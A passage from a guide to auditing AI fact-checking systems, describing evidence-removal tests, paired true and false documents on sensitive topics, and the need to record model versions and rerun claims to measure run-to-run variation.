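2. **Missing evidence.** They repeat the evidence-removal test of Deng and colleagues on local documents, but choose the sentences to delete themselves instead of relying on the checker's citations. As a control, they delete unrelated sentences, which should change nothing.
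3. **Sensitive topics.** They write paired documents like those of Zahraei and colleagues on their own topics. If the checker fails on only the false document in eight pairs and on only the true one in one pair, chance is an unlikely explanation. They also include versions with the evidence removed, to expose a checker that accepts everything.

If the system has two stages or a panel, the audit has to cover both the system's final verdicts and those of each model. Reviewers should record the model version, prompt and threshold, and run some claims twice. Jev changed 7 of its 495 verdicts between two runs, so a difference that small after an update may not be caused by the update. After any larger change to the checker, the writing model or the kind of document, the old error rates no longer apply, and reviewers have to label a new sample to measure the new ones.
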